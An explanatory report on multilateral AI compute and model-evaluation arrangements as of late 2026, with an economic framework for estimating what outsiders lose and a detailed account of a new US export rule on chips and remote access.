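# The costs of staying outside multilateral AI compute and evaluation arrangements

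## The arrangements and who is outside them

Since 2023, governments and AI developers have entered several arrangements on advanced AI. Some cover compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI needs, and others cover how to test AI models. An arrangement here is any agreement on either subject among several states or developers, whether or not it is legally binding. No state or developer belongs to all of them, and many states belong to none.

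An outsider is a state or developer that takes no part in the arrangement under discussion, so a member of one arrangement can be an outsider to another. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI, semiconductor and mineral supply chains that it launched in December 2025. It is an outsider to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that 29 states founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative. China belongs to WAICO but is outside Pax Silica. What an outsider loses depends a good deal on what the arrangement governs, because members can withhold some benefits from outsiders but not others.

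### Compute and model evaluation

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them working together in a data centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. A big cluster of chips uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Officials can count chips and measure their performance. A handful of firms dominate the main steps of production: chip design, fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits. A government with power over one of those steps can see who is building large models, steer chips towards uses it favours, or cut off a developer that breaks the rules.

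Compute is only a proxy for what governments worry about, though. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and some narrow models could be dangerous despite using very little compute. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain.

Model evaluation is structured testing of a model's capabilities, safeguards and behaviour. For example, a tester might measure how well a model finds flaws in software, and then try to persuade it to comply with requests it has refused. A government can use the number of chips in a training run to gauge how much computing power went into a model, but it needs tests to find out what the resulting model can do and how it behaves.

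Chips are much easier to keep from an outsider than published test methods. A chip is a physical object, so one sent to a data centre in Texas cannot also go to Shenzhen. A government can therefore require an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item out of the country, and refuse to grant it. A published test method is a text, usually with some code and a set of questions. Anyone can copy it without depriving the publisher of it, and no one can recall it. Sastry and colleagues draw this contrast between chips and data, algorithms and trained models. They do not discuss test methods, but a published method belongs with the second group.

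An outsider to a compute arrangement may go without chips, while an outsider to a testing arrangement mostly misses early access to models and other people's experience. Testers can, however, keep their best questions secret, and developers can choose who examines a model before release, so members of a testing arrangement may still get something outsiders cannot download. Companies can also rent computing time over the internet, so controlling chip shipments alone does not fully block access to compute.

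### Five arrangements

The membership figures for Pax Silica and WAICO come from a July 2026 opinion article in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah and may have changed since. The network of government testing institutes launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the name used in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025). Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The fourth entry, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, is for companies, not states. The fifth is the dialogue between the United States and China.

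| Arrangement | Members | Subject | Legal force | Stated consequence of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories after the June 2026 summit, among them Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Australia and India | Minerals, energy, semiconductors, computing capacity | Political declaration, no treaty | No penalty; signatories intend to export AI technology jointly to "partner countries", and Daily Sabah reads this as conditional access for non-members |
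| WAICO | 29 founding states, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa; open to any sovereign state | Norms, training, capacity-building | Founding agreement of an intergovernmental organisation; some parliaments had yet to approve it in July 2026; no binding standards | No known penalty |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Methods for testing advanced models, joint tests | None; technical cooperation | No known penalty |
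| EU Code of Practice | AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter | Transparency, copyright, safety and security of general-purpose models | Voluntary, but tied to the EU's binding AI Act | A non-signatory must show by other means that it complies with the Act |
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Risks and benefits of AI; a channel for alerts about serious incidents | Political understanding, no treaty | None; no third state can join |

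The last column contains little because only the Code attaches a definite consequence to staying out, and that consequence falls on companies. For states, the drafters described benefits for members, or at most an intention to treat partners well, so readers have to infer what a state loses by staying out. The Daily Sabah article gives reason for caution about WAICO's benefits too, because in July 2026 the organisation had no budget mechanism and no clear list of projects. A state can hardly lose much by staying out of a body that hasn't settled what it does. China's president, Xi Jinping, had promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, which is a real but modest offer.

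### American chip controls are one state's law

American law, not any of the five arrangements, decides which chips a company in Beijing may buy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the best chip China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier product of the American firm Nvidia. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department went further with an interim rule. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the rule puts exports of processors to several countries under closer scrutiny and restricts Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers.

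That rule reaches data centres in third countries that rent computing time to Chinese customers, so it has the geographical spread of an international regime but none of the other features. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. No other government had a vote on it, and none can join or leave it. It reaches abroad because so much of the supply chain runs through a few firms, a concentration that Sastry and colleagues describe. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but there was no body where China could object as a member.

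A state may be short of chips because of an American licensing decision. It would be a mistake to attribute that shortage to its absence from Pax Silica or the testing network, because the state might have faced it even as a member.

### The US–China dialogue

The dialogue goes back to Donald Trump's state visit to China in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* reported that Beijing confirmed after the visit that the two countries would hold formal talks on AI governance. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry placed it under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

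When Xi visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each side would then have to tell the other. Three days after the announcement, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo welcomed further exchanges but said China wants the United Nations to remain the main channel for doing so, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

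On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would make the dialogue a kind of testing arrangement between the two countries whose models matter most. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that a human must take part in any decision to launch a major military operation.

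It is unclear how far this last result can be relied on. VOA noted that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments have not yet agreed on what counts as a major operation. Trump's own position is also unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but Mint relayed a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations.

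The presidents did not publicly discuss chips. The new American rule took effect on the day they met, but *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a news analysis, found no mention of chip controls in Beijing's account of the meeting. udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report whose title means roughly "China–US AI dialogue takes the stage", gave 27 November as the date of the next round of working-level talks. No public result of that round has come to light, so the exchange of testing practice is still only expected.

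### Four ways of being outside

Some outsiders were never invited. Britain runs one of the largest government institutes for testing AI models but has no seat in the US–China dialogue. Because the dialogue is bilateral, Britain cannot apply for a seat or gain one by making concessions.

Others could have joined but declined. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the EU Code of Practice, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No G7 government is a member of WAICO, and this also looks like a choice, since any sovereign state can join.

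Withdrawal is rarer, and there is no well-known case among the five arrangements. The nearest example, slightly outside the field, is the United States, which announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. UNESCO is the UN agency that issued the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. A state that withdraws has experienced membership, so its judgement of what membership is worth is more informative than that of a state that was never invited.

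Some states outside the Pax Silica coalition have joined WAICO, which may not be a full rival to it. Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO and has signed neither the Pax Silica declaration nor the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, which 35 countries signed at the coalition's June summit. But Pakistan also has a $500 million rare-earth partnership with the United States, and Kazakhstan has signed on to WAICO as well as both Pax Silica documents. According to the Daily Sabah article, the two bodies do not compete in the same area, since one organises materials and the other norms. If so, joining one harms a state's standing with the other less than the Cold War comparison would suggest.

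### The count of 118 states

The usual figure for the number of outsiders, 118 states, comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The body counted which states had taken part in seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN: the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, ministerial statements by the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits on AI safety, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. Seven states took part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, took part in none.

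The body therefore counted participation in the initiatives. Six of the seven produced principles or declarations, and the other produced a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. None of them provided chips. A state among the 118 had no say in the wording, which is a loss, but the figure cannot show that it had less compute or worse tests as a result.

The count also predates WAICO by about two years. Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa are among WAICO's 29 founders, but they belong to the G20 and so were never among the 118. At most 25 founders could have come from the 118, so at least 93 of those states would still be outside both WAICO and the original seven. Newer membership lists give a similar picture. By Daily Sabah's count, 63 states signed at least one of the Pax Silica declaration, the joint statement and the WAICO agreement, which leaves around 130 of the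 UN's 193 members that signed none.

### No national compute quotas

A binding quota is a legal limit on how much each participant may produce, use, emit or catch. No arrangement in force in December 2026 sets one for compute. The Pax Silica signatories want to expand supply among themselves. WAICO has no binding standards, the testing network cannot impose limits, and the EU Code puts duties on developers but does not ration compute among countries. The Shenzhen talks produced no announced limit on either side's chips or data centres.

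The closest anyone has come is the AI Diffusion rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025. It would have capped the combined performance of the advanced chips that most countries could import, measured by total processing performance, the metric used in US export rules. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even if enforced, the caps would have been imposed by the seller, since the importing countries had not agreed to them and the United States had set none for itself.

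## How to measure the cost of staying outside

The cost of staying outside an arrangement is the difference between an outsider's position and the position it would have had as a member. Nobody can observe the second position, so anyone measuring the cost has to estimate it. Comparing the outsider with its own past is easier because the past is on record, but that measures how its position has changed over time rather than the cost of staying outside.

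The cost of staying outside an arrangement is the difference between what a country has and what it would have had as a member. Suppose a country's AI sector produced 80 units of value a year before an arrangement began and produces 90 now, with the country still outside, but would have produced 120 if the country had joined. Staying outside costs it 30 units a year, even though the sector has grown by 10. That growth may have come from chips and models improving for everyone, in which case it is no evidence that staying outside was free. Comparing with the past can also overstate the cost. If a worldwide recession had cut the sector from 80 to 60, and membership would have kept it at 62, staying outside would have cost 2 units a year, not 20.

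### The formula

Members may withhold benefits from an outsider or penalise it, and the outsider may have to adapt to rules that it had no part in writing. Against these losses stand the obligations it avoids and any benefits it would have to give up by joining. In one line:

**Net cost = V(1 − s) + P + A − O − F**

Every term is in the same unit over the same period, such as millions of dollars a year. A positive result means the outsider would have been better off inside.

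V is the value to the outsider of what members keep for themselves, such as early access to a model, chips that suppliers reserve for partners, or a say in the wording of a rule. The letter s stands for the share of V that the outsider can replace, minus any extra cost of the substitute compared with membership. If a state can replace 80 units out of 100, but the substitute costs 10 units more than membership, then s is 0.7.

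P covers penalties, which are harms that members do to outsiders for being outside, such as an extra tariff. One way to tell a penalty from a withheld benefit is to imagine that the arrangement had never existed. The outsider would not face the tariff, so the tariff is a penalty. The outsider would still lack early access to models, because the members created that access, so the access belongs in V.

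A is the extra cost of adapting to other people's rules. Members have to follow the rules too, so A includes only what an outsider spends beyond what a member would. For example, if a developer that declines to sign the EU Code of Practice spends more than signatories do to show that it complies with the AI Act, the difference is part of A.

O is the value of the obligations the outsider avoids, such as fees, inspections, reporting, or limits on what it may build. F is the value of the benefits it enjoys now and would lose by joining. For example, a state might buy chips from a rival bloc that would stop selling to it if the state joined.

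Many benefits reach outsiders anyway. A published test method, for example, is free to members and outsiders alike, so it does not affect the comparison. If a testing network's work is worth 100 to a member and the network publishes four-fifths of it, V is 20. Entering the full 100 is probably the easiest way to overstate the cost of staying outside. A free benefit counts, as part of F, only if joining would end it.

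### A hypothetical case

Take an invented state outside an invented compute arrangement. Members withhold chips and computing time worth 100 to it, and it can replace 70% of that value elsewhere. They impose no penalty. The state spends 10 on adapting to the members' technical standards, avoids obligations worth 15, and would give up nothing by joining. So V = 100, s = 0.7, P = 0, A = 10, O = 15 and F = 0:

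100 × (1 − 0.7) + 0 + 10 − 15 − 0 = 25

The state is 25 units worse off than it would have been as a member. Counting everything that members withhold would put its loss at 100 units, four times as much.

With these numbers, each further percentage point that the state can replace lowers the cost by 1. At s = 0.95, the remaining loss of 5 plus the 10 spent on adaptation equals the 15 in avoided obligations, so the net cost is zero. Above that share, the state is better off outside. In general, the break-even share is 1 − (O + F − P − A)/V. If penalties and adaptation together exceed O + F, the break-even share is above 1, so even a perfect substitute would leave the state worse off outside.

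A rough estimate of s gives a very rough estimate of the net cost. If the state could replace anywhere from half to nine-tenths of V, the net cost could be anywhere from 45 to 5.

### Club goods

Whether members have a reason to withhold anything depends on the kind of good they share. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan 1965) pointed out that economic theory had dealt mainly with two extremes. When one person consumes a purely private good, there is that much less for everyone else, while one person's use of a purely public good takes nothing from anyone. Buchanan studied the goods in between, which are best shared by more than one person but not by an unlimited number. Economists now call such a good a club good if the group can also easily exclude non-members.

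His main example is a swimming pool. Another member lowers everyone's fee but makes the pool more crowded, and the club is the right size when the two effects balance. If the pool costs 1,000 a year, ten members pay 100 each. An eleventh would lower the fee to about 91, so the ten should admit him only if each would pay less than 9 to avoid the extra crowding. A purely public good never gets crowded, so there is no limit to how large its club should be.

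When more members share scarce chips, there are soon fewer for each, so members of a compute arrangement have an ordinary economic reason to keep others out. Members of a testing arrangement have less reason to do so, because any number of people can use a published test method without limiting anyone else's use of it. Secret test questions are more like chips, because each additional person who sees them makes a leak more likely.

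Buchanan adds that the theory applies only where people join for economic reasons, not for companionship. Some governments may well sign a declaration on AI to show which countries they align with. The theory is of little use in predicting how large a coalition of that sort will grow.

### Free-riding and agreements that enforce themselves

When members cannot exclude anyone, an outsider can free-ride, enjoying a public good without contributing to it. V, P, A and F in the formula are then all zero, so the net cost is −O and a state gains by staying outside. If every state reasons this way, nobody supplies the good.

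Within a country, courts can enforce a contract that solves this problem, but no such authority stands over states. Barrett therefore argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty must be self-enforcing: each state has to find it worthwhile to join and comply, given what the others will do. Threats can help only if they are credible, and punishing an outsider usually hurts the punisher too. Free-riding is hardest to deter where cooperation would achieve the most, because large gains tend to come with a large temptation to free-ride. Deterring it then takes heavy punishments, which are the least credible. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) had already concluded from two models that such treaties can do little to improve matters.

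Barrett thinks it is harder to get states to join an agreement than to stop members from cheating, though many lawyers and diplomats worry more about cheating. The worst a party can credibly do is behave as if it had never signed, so a punishment strong enough to keep states from staying out will also deter cheating.

His argument also implies that the cost of staying outside is harder to observe. If a threat of sanctions is credible and large enough, nobody defies it, so nobody has to carry it out. Barrett gives the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, which threatened non-parties with trade restrictions. A researcher who added up the penalties states had incurred might record P as close to zero and conclude that staying outside cost little, even though the threat was a large part of why so few states did so. The states still outside an arrangement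 are also likely to be those that lose least by it, so their experience is a poor guide to what members would lose by leaving.

A long membership list doesn't prove success either. States can negotiate by consensus until everyone signs, and still free-ride by agreeing to do very little. In that case O is small, but V is likely to be small too.

A state's cost of staying outside can change as other states join, even if its own policy stays the same. Barrett notes that when outsiders face sanctions, each state prefers to join once enough others have. An outsider can still trade with nearly every other state when the coalition has three members, but not when it has a hundred.

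### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015) quantified this reasoning in *Climate Clubs*. In his proposed club, each member keeps its domestic price of carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed target, and all members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He divided the world into 15 regions, assumed that each would pursue its own national income, and looked for stable clubs, meaning clubs that no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. He tested four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 a ton, with eleven tariff rates from 0 to 10%.

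With no tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At a target price of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of 2% or more was enough for full participation. At $50, a tariff of about 5% was needed to get most of the possible benefit, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not bring every region in. This is because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive, which raises O in the formula, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. At $100, so many regions preferred to pay the tariff that few members remained to charge it.

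Nordhaus also analyzes the choice facing the United States when the target is $25 and all other high-income countries are members. The table gives his figures in billions of 2011 dollars a year. They fit the formula if s, A and F are zero.

| Tariff on outsiders | V: gains open only to members | P: losses from the tariff | O: cost of emission cuts avoided | Net cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
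| None | 3.4 | 0 | 11.6 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 40.1 | 15.6 | 11.6 | 44.1 |

Staying out saves the United States $8.2 billion without the tariff but costs it $44.1 billion with the tariff. Most of the change comes from V, because a member gains $36.7 billion by charging the tariff to the countries still outside. The remaining $3.4 billion of V is the climate damage that America's own emission cuts would prevent at home.

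In the same example, the measured cost of staying outside depends heavily on the comparison. Nordhaus's baseline is a world in which nobody cuts emissions. Compared with that baseline, the United States is only $8.6 billion worse off outside the 4% club, about a fifth of what it loses compared with membership.

These results generously assume that outsiders do not retaliate and that governments have rewritten trade law to allow the tariff. The tariffs also benefit the countries that charge them, which is unusual for a sanction. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled a full embargo on free-riders and found that, depending on how much countries differed, it could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases where the embargo would have held the agreement together, the threat was not credible. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, also warned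 that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

Refusing to sell chips looks more like an embargo than a small tariff, since the seller loses revenue. If a government threatened to refuse sales purely to recruit members, outsiders might reasonably doubt that it would follow through. A refusal on security grounds is easier to believe, but a government that fears what a rival will do with its chips would probably refuse to sell them whether or not the rival joined the arrangement.

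### Agreements that make the old position unavailable

Gruber (1999), in *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, argues that an agreement states join freely can still leave some of them worse off than before. In his account, the governments of Mexico and Canada strongly disliked the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), but joined without being coerced because they did not want to be left behind. In *Ruling the World*, he calls the force at work "go-it-alone power". States that would benefit from an arrangement even if others stayed out can go ahead without them, and the others then lose the option of keeping things as they were.

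In a hypothetical example, a state's position is worth 100 before its neighbours form a bloc. Afterwards, it is worth 70 if the state stays out and 85 if it joins. Joining is the better choice, but it still leaves the state 15 worse off than before. If the state stays out, it loses 30, but only 15 of that (85 − 70) is the cost of staying out. The other 15 (100 − 85) is due to the bloc's existence, and the state loses it either way.

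A government's complaint that an AI coalition has damaged it may be justified without being an argument against joining. A coalition can also benefit countries that stay outside it. Nordhaus found that even regions outside his climate club would be better off with the club than without it, as long as the tariff and the carbon price were modest, because they benefit from other regions' emission cuts.

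Rosecrance (2001), in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, credited Gruber with new insight into why states join such institutions, but disagreed with his explanation of why the institutions have grown stronger and more numerous. Still, the pattern Gruber describes is possible, so a rush of new members cannot by itself show that an arrangement makes its members better off than they were before it existed.

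### Separating membership from other causes

Comparing members with outsiders shows the cost of staying outside only if the two groups are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. In Nordhaus's climate club model, Canada joins in 88% of the cases with a tariff and South Africa in 45%, largely because South Africa's economy emits more carbon per unit of output. Such countries would have different incomes even without a club. Comparing how members and outsiders behave can mislead in the same way because, as Barrett observes, states may sign only what they would have been happy to do anyway.

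The problem is severe with chips. A supplier's government may refuse a country chips because it suspects diversion (the transfer of controlled goods to an unauthorised user or destination) or regards the country as a military rival. Either concern could also keep the country from being invited to join a coalition. The country would then have neither chips nor membership, but signing would not have brought it the chips.

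In an invented example, eight of ten members get the chips they ask for, but only three of ten outsiders do. Membership seems to raise the chance from 30% to 80%. But the supplier distrusts six of the outsiders and refuses them all, while it distrusts none of the members. Of the four outsiders it trusts, three get their chips, or 75%. Comparing only trusted countries therefore shrinks the gap from 50 percentage points to five, which is too small to mean much with so few countries.

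Dates can rule out some explanations. The AI Diffusion rule came eleven months before Pax Silica, so its import caps cannot have been a response to anyone's failure to sign. The wording of a rule can also help establish a cause. If a licensing rule made membership a condition of approval, staying outside would directly cause a country to be denied a license.

The best evidence would come from comparing a state that joins with a similar state that stays out. If the joiner's approval rate for export licences rose from 60% to 80%, and the other state's rose from 60% to 75% over the same months, membership would explain about 5 of the joiner's 20 points. Even those 5 points would be doubtful if the supplier had invited the joiner because relations were already improving. Comparisons this close will be hard to find for a coalition with only 24 signatories, several of which were American allies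 long before they signed.

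## Access to chips and rented computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for most of that time it did not restrict renting computing time on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, took the view in January 2009 that a business supplying computing capacity over a network is not exporting anything. It repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

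Companies in China widely used the gap. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, importing far more than the size of their economies would suggest. Operators there built data centres and rented computing time to Chinese customers. Smugglers probably also moved some of the chips on to China, though Chinese companies had less need for smuggled chips while renting seemed legal.

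The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, while the Bureau of Industry and Security collects comments until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a new licence requirement for data centres anywhere in the world that supply a lot of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence to receive advanced chips, whoever their customers are.

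### An order for 2,000 chips

Suppose a Malaysian company orders 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, built into servers, for a data centre in Johor. It plans to rent 500 of them to a company headquartered in Shanghai and the rest to customers in Malaysia and Japan.

The supplier first classifies the goods. US rules list advanced AI chips under the code 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, so they cover both the H100 and the servers in the order. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip subject to these controls remains subject to them after a foreign company builds it into its own server. Buying the servers from a Taiwanese or Japanese assembler would therefore not avoid the controls.

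Whether the supplier needs a licence also depends on where the chips are going. It needs one to ship them to Malaysia, even if every customer of the data centre is Malaysian. The same order for a data centre in France would not need a licence on this ground.

The supplier must then find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent company have their headquarters. If either is in the United States, the supplier can ship to Malaysia without a licence, as long as it sends BIS a monthly report. The report names the parties and their parents, any other end users, and the type, quantity and performance of the chips. An order needs a licence wherever the chips go if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and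 Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) summarises the guidance in which BIS confirmed this. A Shanghai company therefore cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary in Paris. The buyer in the example is Malaysian, so its order still needs the licence for Malaysia.

The supplier then has to work out how much computing power the data centre will provide to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A separate licence requirement applies above 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The 500 chips for the Shanghai customer come to about 7.9 million, which is below the limit. With 800 chips, the arrangement would exceed it, and the requirement would apply in France too. It would also apply if Microsoft owned the data centre. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this part of the rule has no exception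 for data centres that American companies operate.

Indirect access also counts, so if the Japanese customer rented 400 chips to train a model for another Shanghai company, those chips could take the total to 900. The supplier is therefore expected to ask the data centre how it checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

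The one exception is for computing power used only in commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for online shops and social media. The supplier has to notify BIS, and the exception does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

Suppose BIS grants the Malaysian company its licence, and a year later the Shanghai customer asks for 800 chips instead of 500. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)" even though no hardware moves, so the operator needs new authorisation. A company that had bought the data centre from the original importer would need it too. Suppliers must warn buyers about this requirement when they ship.

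It is unclear whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale notes that the agency had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to control remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. A successful court challenge might weaken the controls on renting, but the licence requirement for physical shipments to the five countries looks safer because it is a more familiar kind of export control.

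### The threshold is about 760 H100s

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's specifications give the fastest version of the H100 about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, leaving out a feature that can double the figure by skipping zeros. The calculation is then:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips, to the nearest chip

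It takes about 760 H100s, the figure usually given, to reach the threshold of about 12 million TPP (total processing performance), with each chip's score rounded down to 15,800. The number falls as chips improve. The newer B200 scores roughly 36,000 on Nvidia's figures, so about 333 of them reach the threshold.

The threshold applies to the computing power that restricted companies receive, regardless of the data centre's size. An operator with 10,000 H100s can rent 700 of them to Chinese companies without passing the threshold, but an operator with 800 would pass it by renting them all to such companies. Chips at different sites are counted together if the sites share workloads as one system, so 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore would count as 800. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to consider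 keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

Law firms describe the counting slightly differently. National Law Review refers to access for "a company" from a restricted country, whereas WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" receive. The difference matters to an operator with three Chinese customers that rent 300 H100s each, because none of them passes the threshold alone but together they have 900 chips. That operator would be wise to assume that BIS counts their chips together until the agency says otherwise.

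The threshold also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented, because TPP measures speed. Renting 750 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while renting 800 for a week exceeds it. Running 750 H100s for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform roughly 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about seven times what OpenAI reported using to train GPT-3 in 2020, but a small fraction of what leading developers now use for their largest models. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to do a good deal of research and to run finished models.

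It might also rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Under the wording the law firms describe, none of those data centres would exceed the limit. Splitting the chips this way would be of limited use for a large training run, which needs chips to work closely together, but more practical for running many copies of a model. BIS can respond by telling a supplier directly that a particular shipment needs a licence.

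### How officials decide

Needing a licence is a much smaller obstacle when officials expect to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants a licence unless it finds a reason not to, whereas an applicant facing a presumption of denial has to persuade BIS not to refuse. The table combines the review policies in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) with National Law Review's account of the five countries. Groups D:1 and D:4 are longer lists of countries that the United States considers national security or missile concerns.

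| Shipment of covered chips | Licence needed? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Certain lower-performance chips to China or Macau, or to companies with headquarters there | Yes | Case by case |
| Any other covered chips to D:5 countries or Macau, or to their companies elsewhere | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, for a company that is not American | Yes | Case by case |
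| To the same five countries, for a company with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent | No, if the supplier reports monthly | None |
| To the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | Yes, unless the recipient and all end users are on an approved list | Presumption of approval |
| To D:1 or D:4 countries that have no stricter or more favourable treatment | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| To a data centre in any country that supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to restricted companies | Yes | Case by case |

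A shipment can fall into more than one row. For instance, a shipment to a Malaysian data centre with a large Chinese customer has to satisfy both the rule for Malaysia and the rule for data centres.

For the five countries, BIS considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective each country's export controls are, and how well that country works with BIS on enforcement. It has not explained how much weight it gives each factor. The five countries' export controls differ. Maria Monica Wihardja of the ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute told CNA (*US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*) that Singapore and Malaysia have strategic trade laws, while Thailand has not fully implemented its system and Indonesia has no dedicated one. But Malaysia's law has a large gap. The country's trade ministry said in June 2025 that the law did not control AI servers.

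The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the US control system. These threats concern how a government polices chips, and BIS does not list coalition membership among its three review factors.

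A separate US rule of July 2026 gives the UAE better terms. Emirati buyers usually need a licence, as Malaysian buyers do, but BIS starts from a presumption of approval for Emirati buyers. Some recipients need no licence. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says this treatment does not override the limit on serving Chinese customers. An approved Emirati data centre that wants to rent 800 H100s to a Shanghai company still has to apply for a licence.

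The rule also affects companies that design their own chips and pay a factory elsewhere to make them. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and BIS has removed some of the ways to show otherwise when the designer comes from one of the five countries or from groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. Holland & Knight warns of immediate disruption for designers in other countries, including Israel, unless BIS has already approved them. A start-up in São Paulo that had never bought an American chip could therefore need American permission to receive chips it designed from a factory in Taiwan.

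### Data centres that already serve Chinese companies

An operator that was already supplying "significant" computing power to restricted companies before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. The rule does not define "significant" for this purpose, but A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12,000,000 TPP.

This deadline applies only to operators with enough Chinese or other restricted customers, in any country, but The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026) described it as a deadline for data centre operators in Malaysia in general. A Malaysian operator without such customers still needs a licence for new chips, but it can apply at any time and keep running the chips it has. Shipments already on their way on 19 November had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

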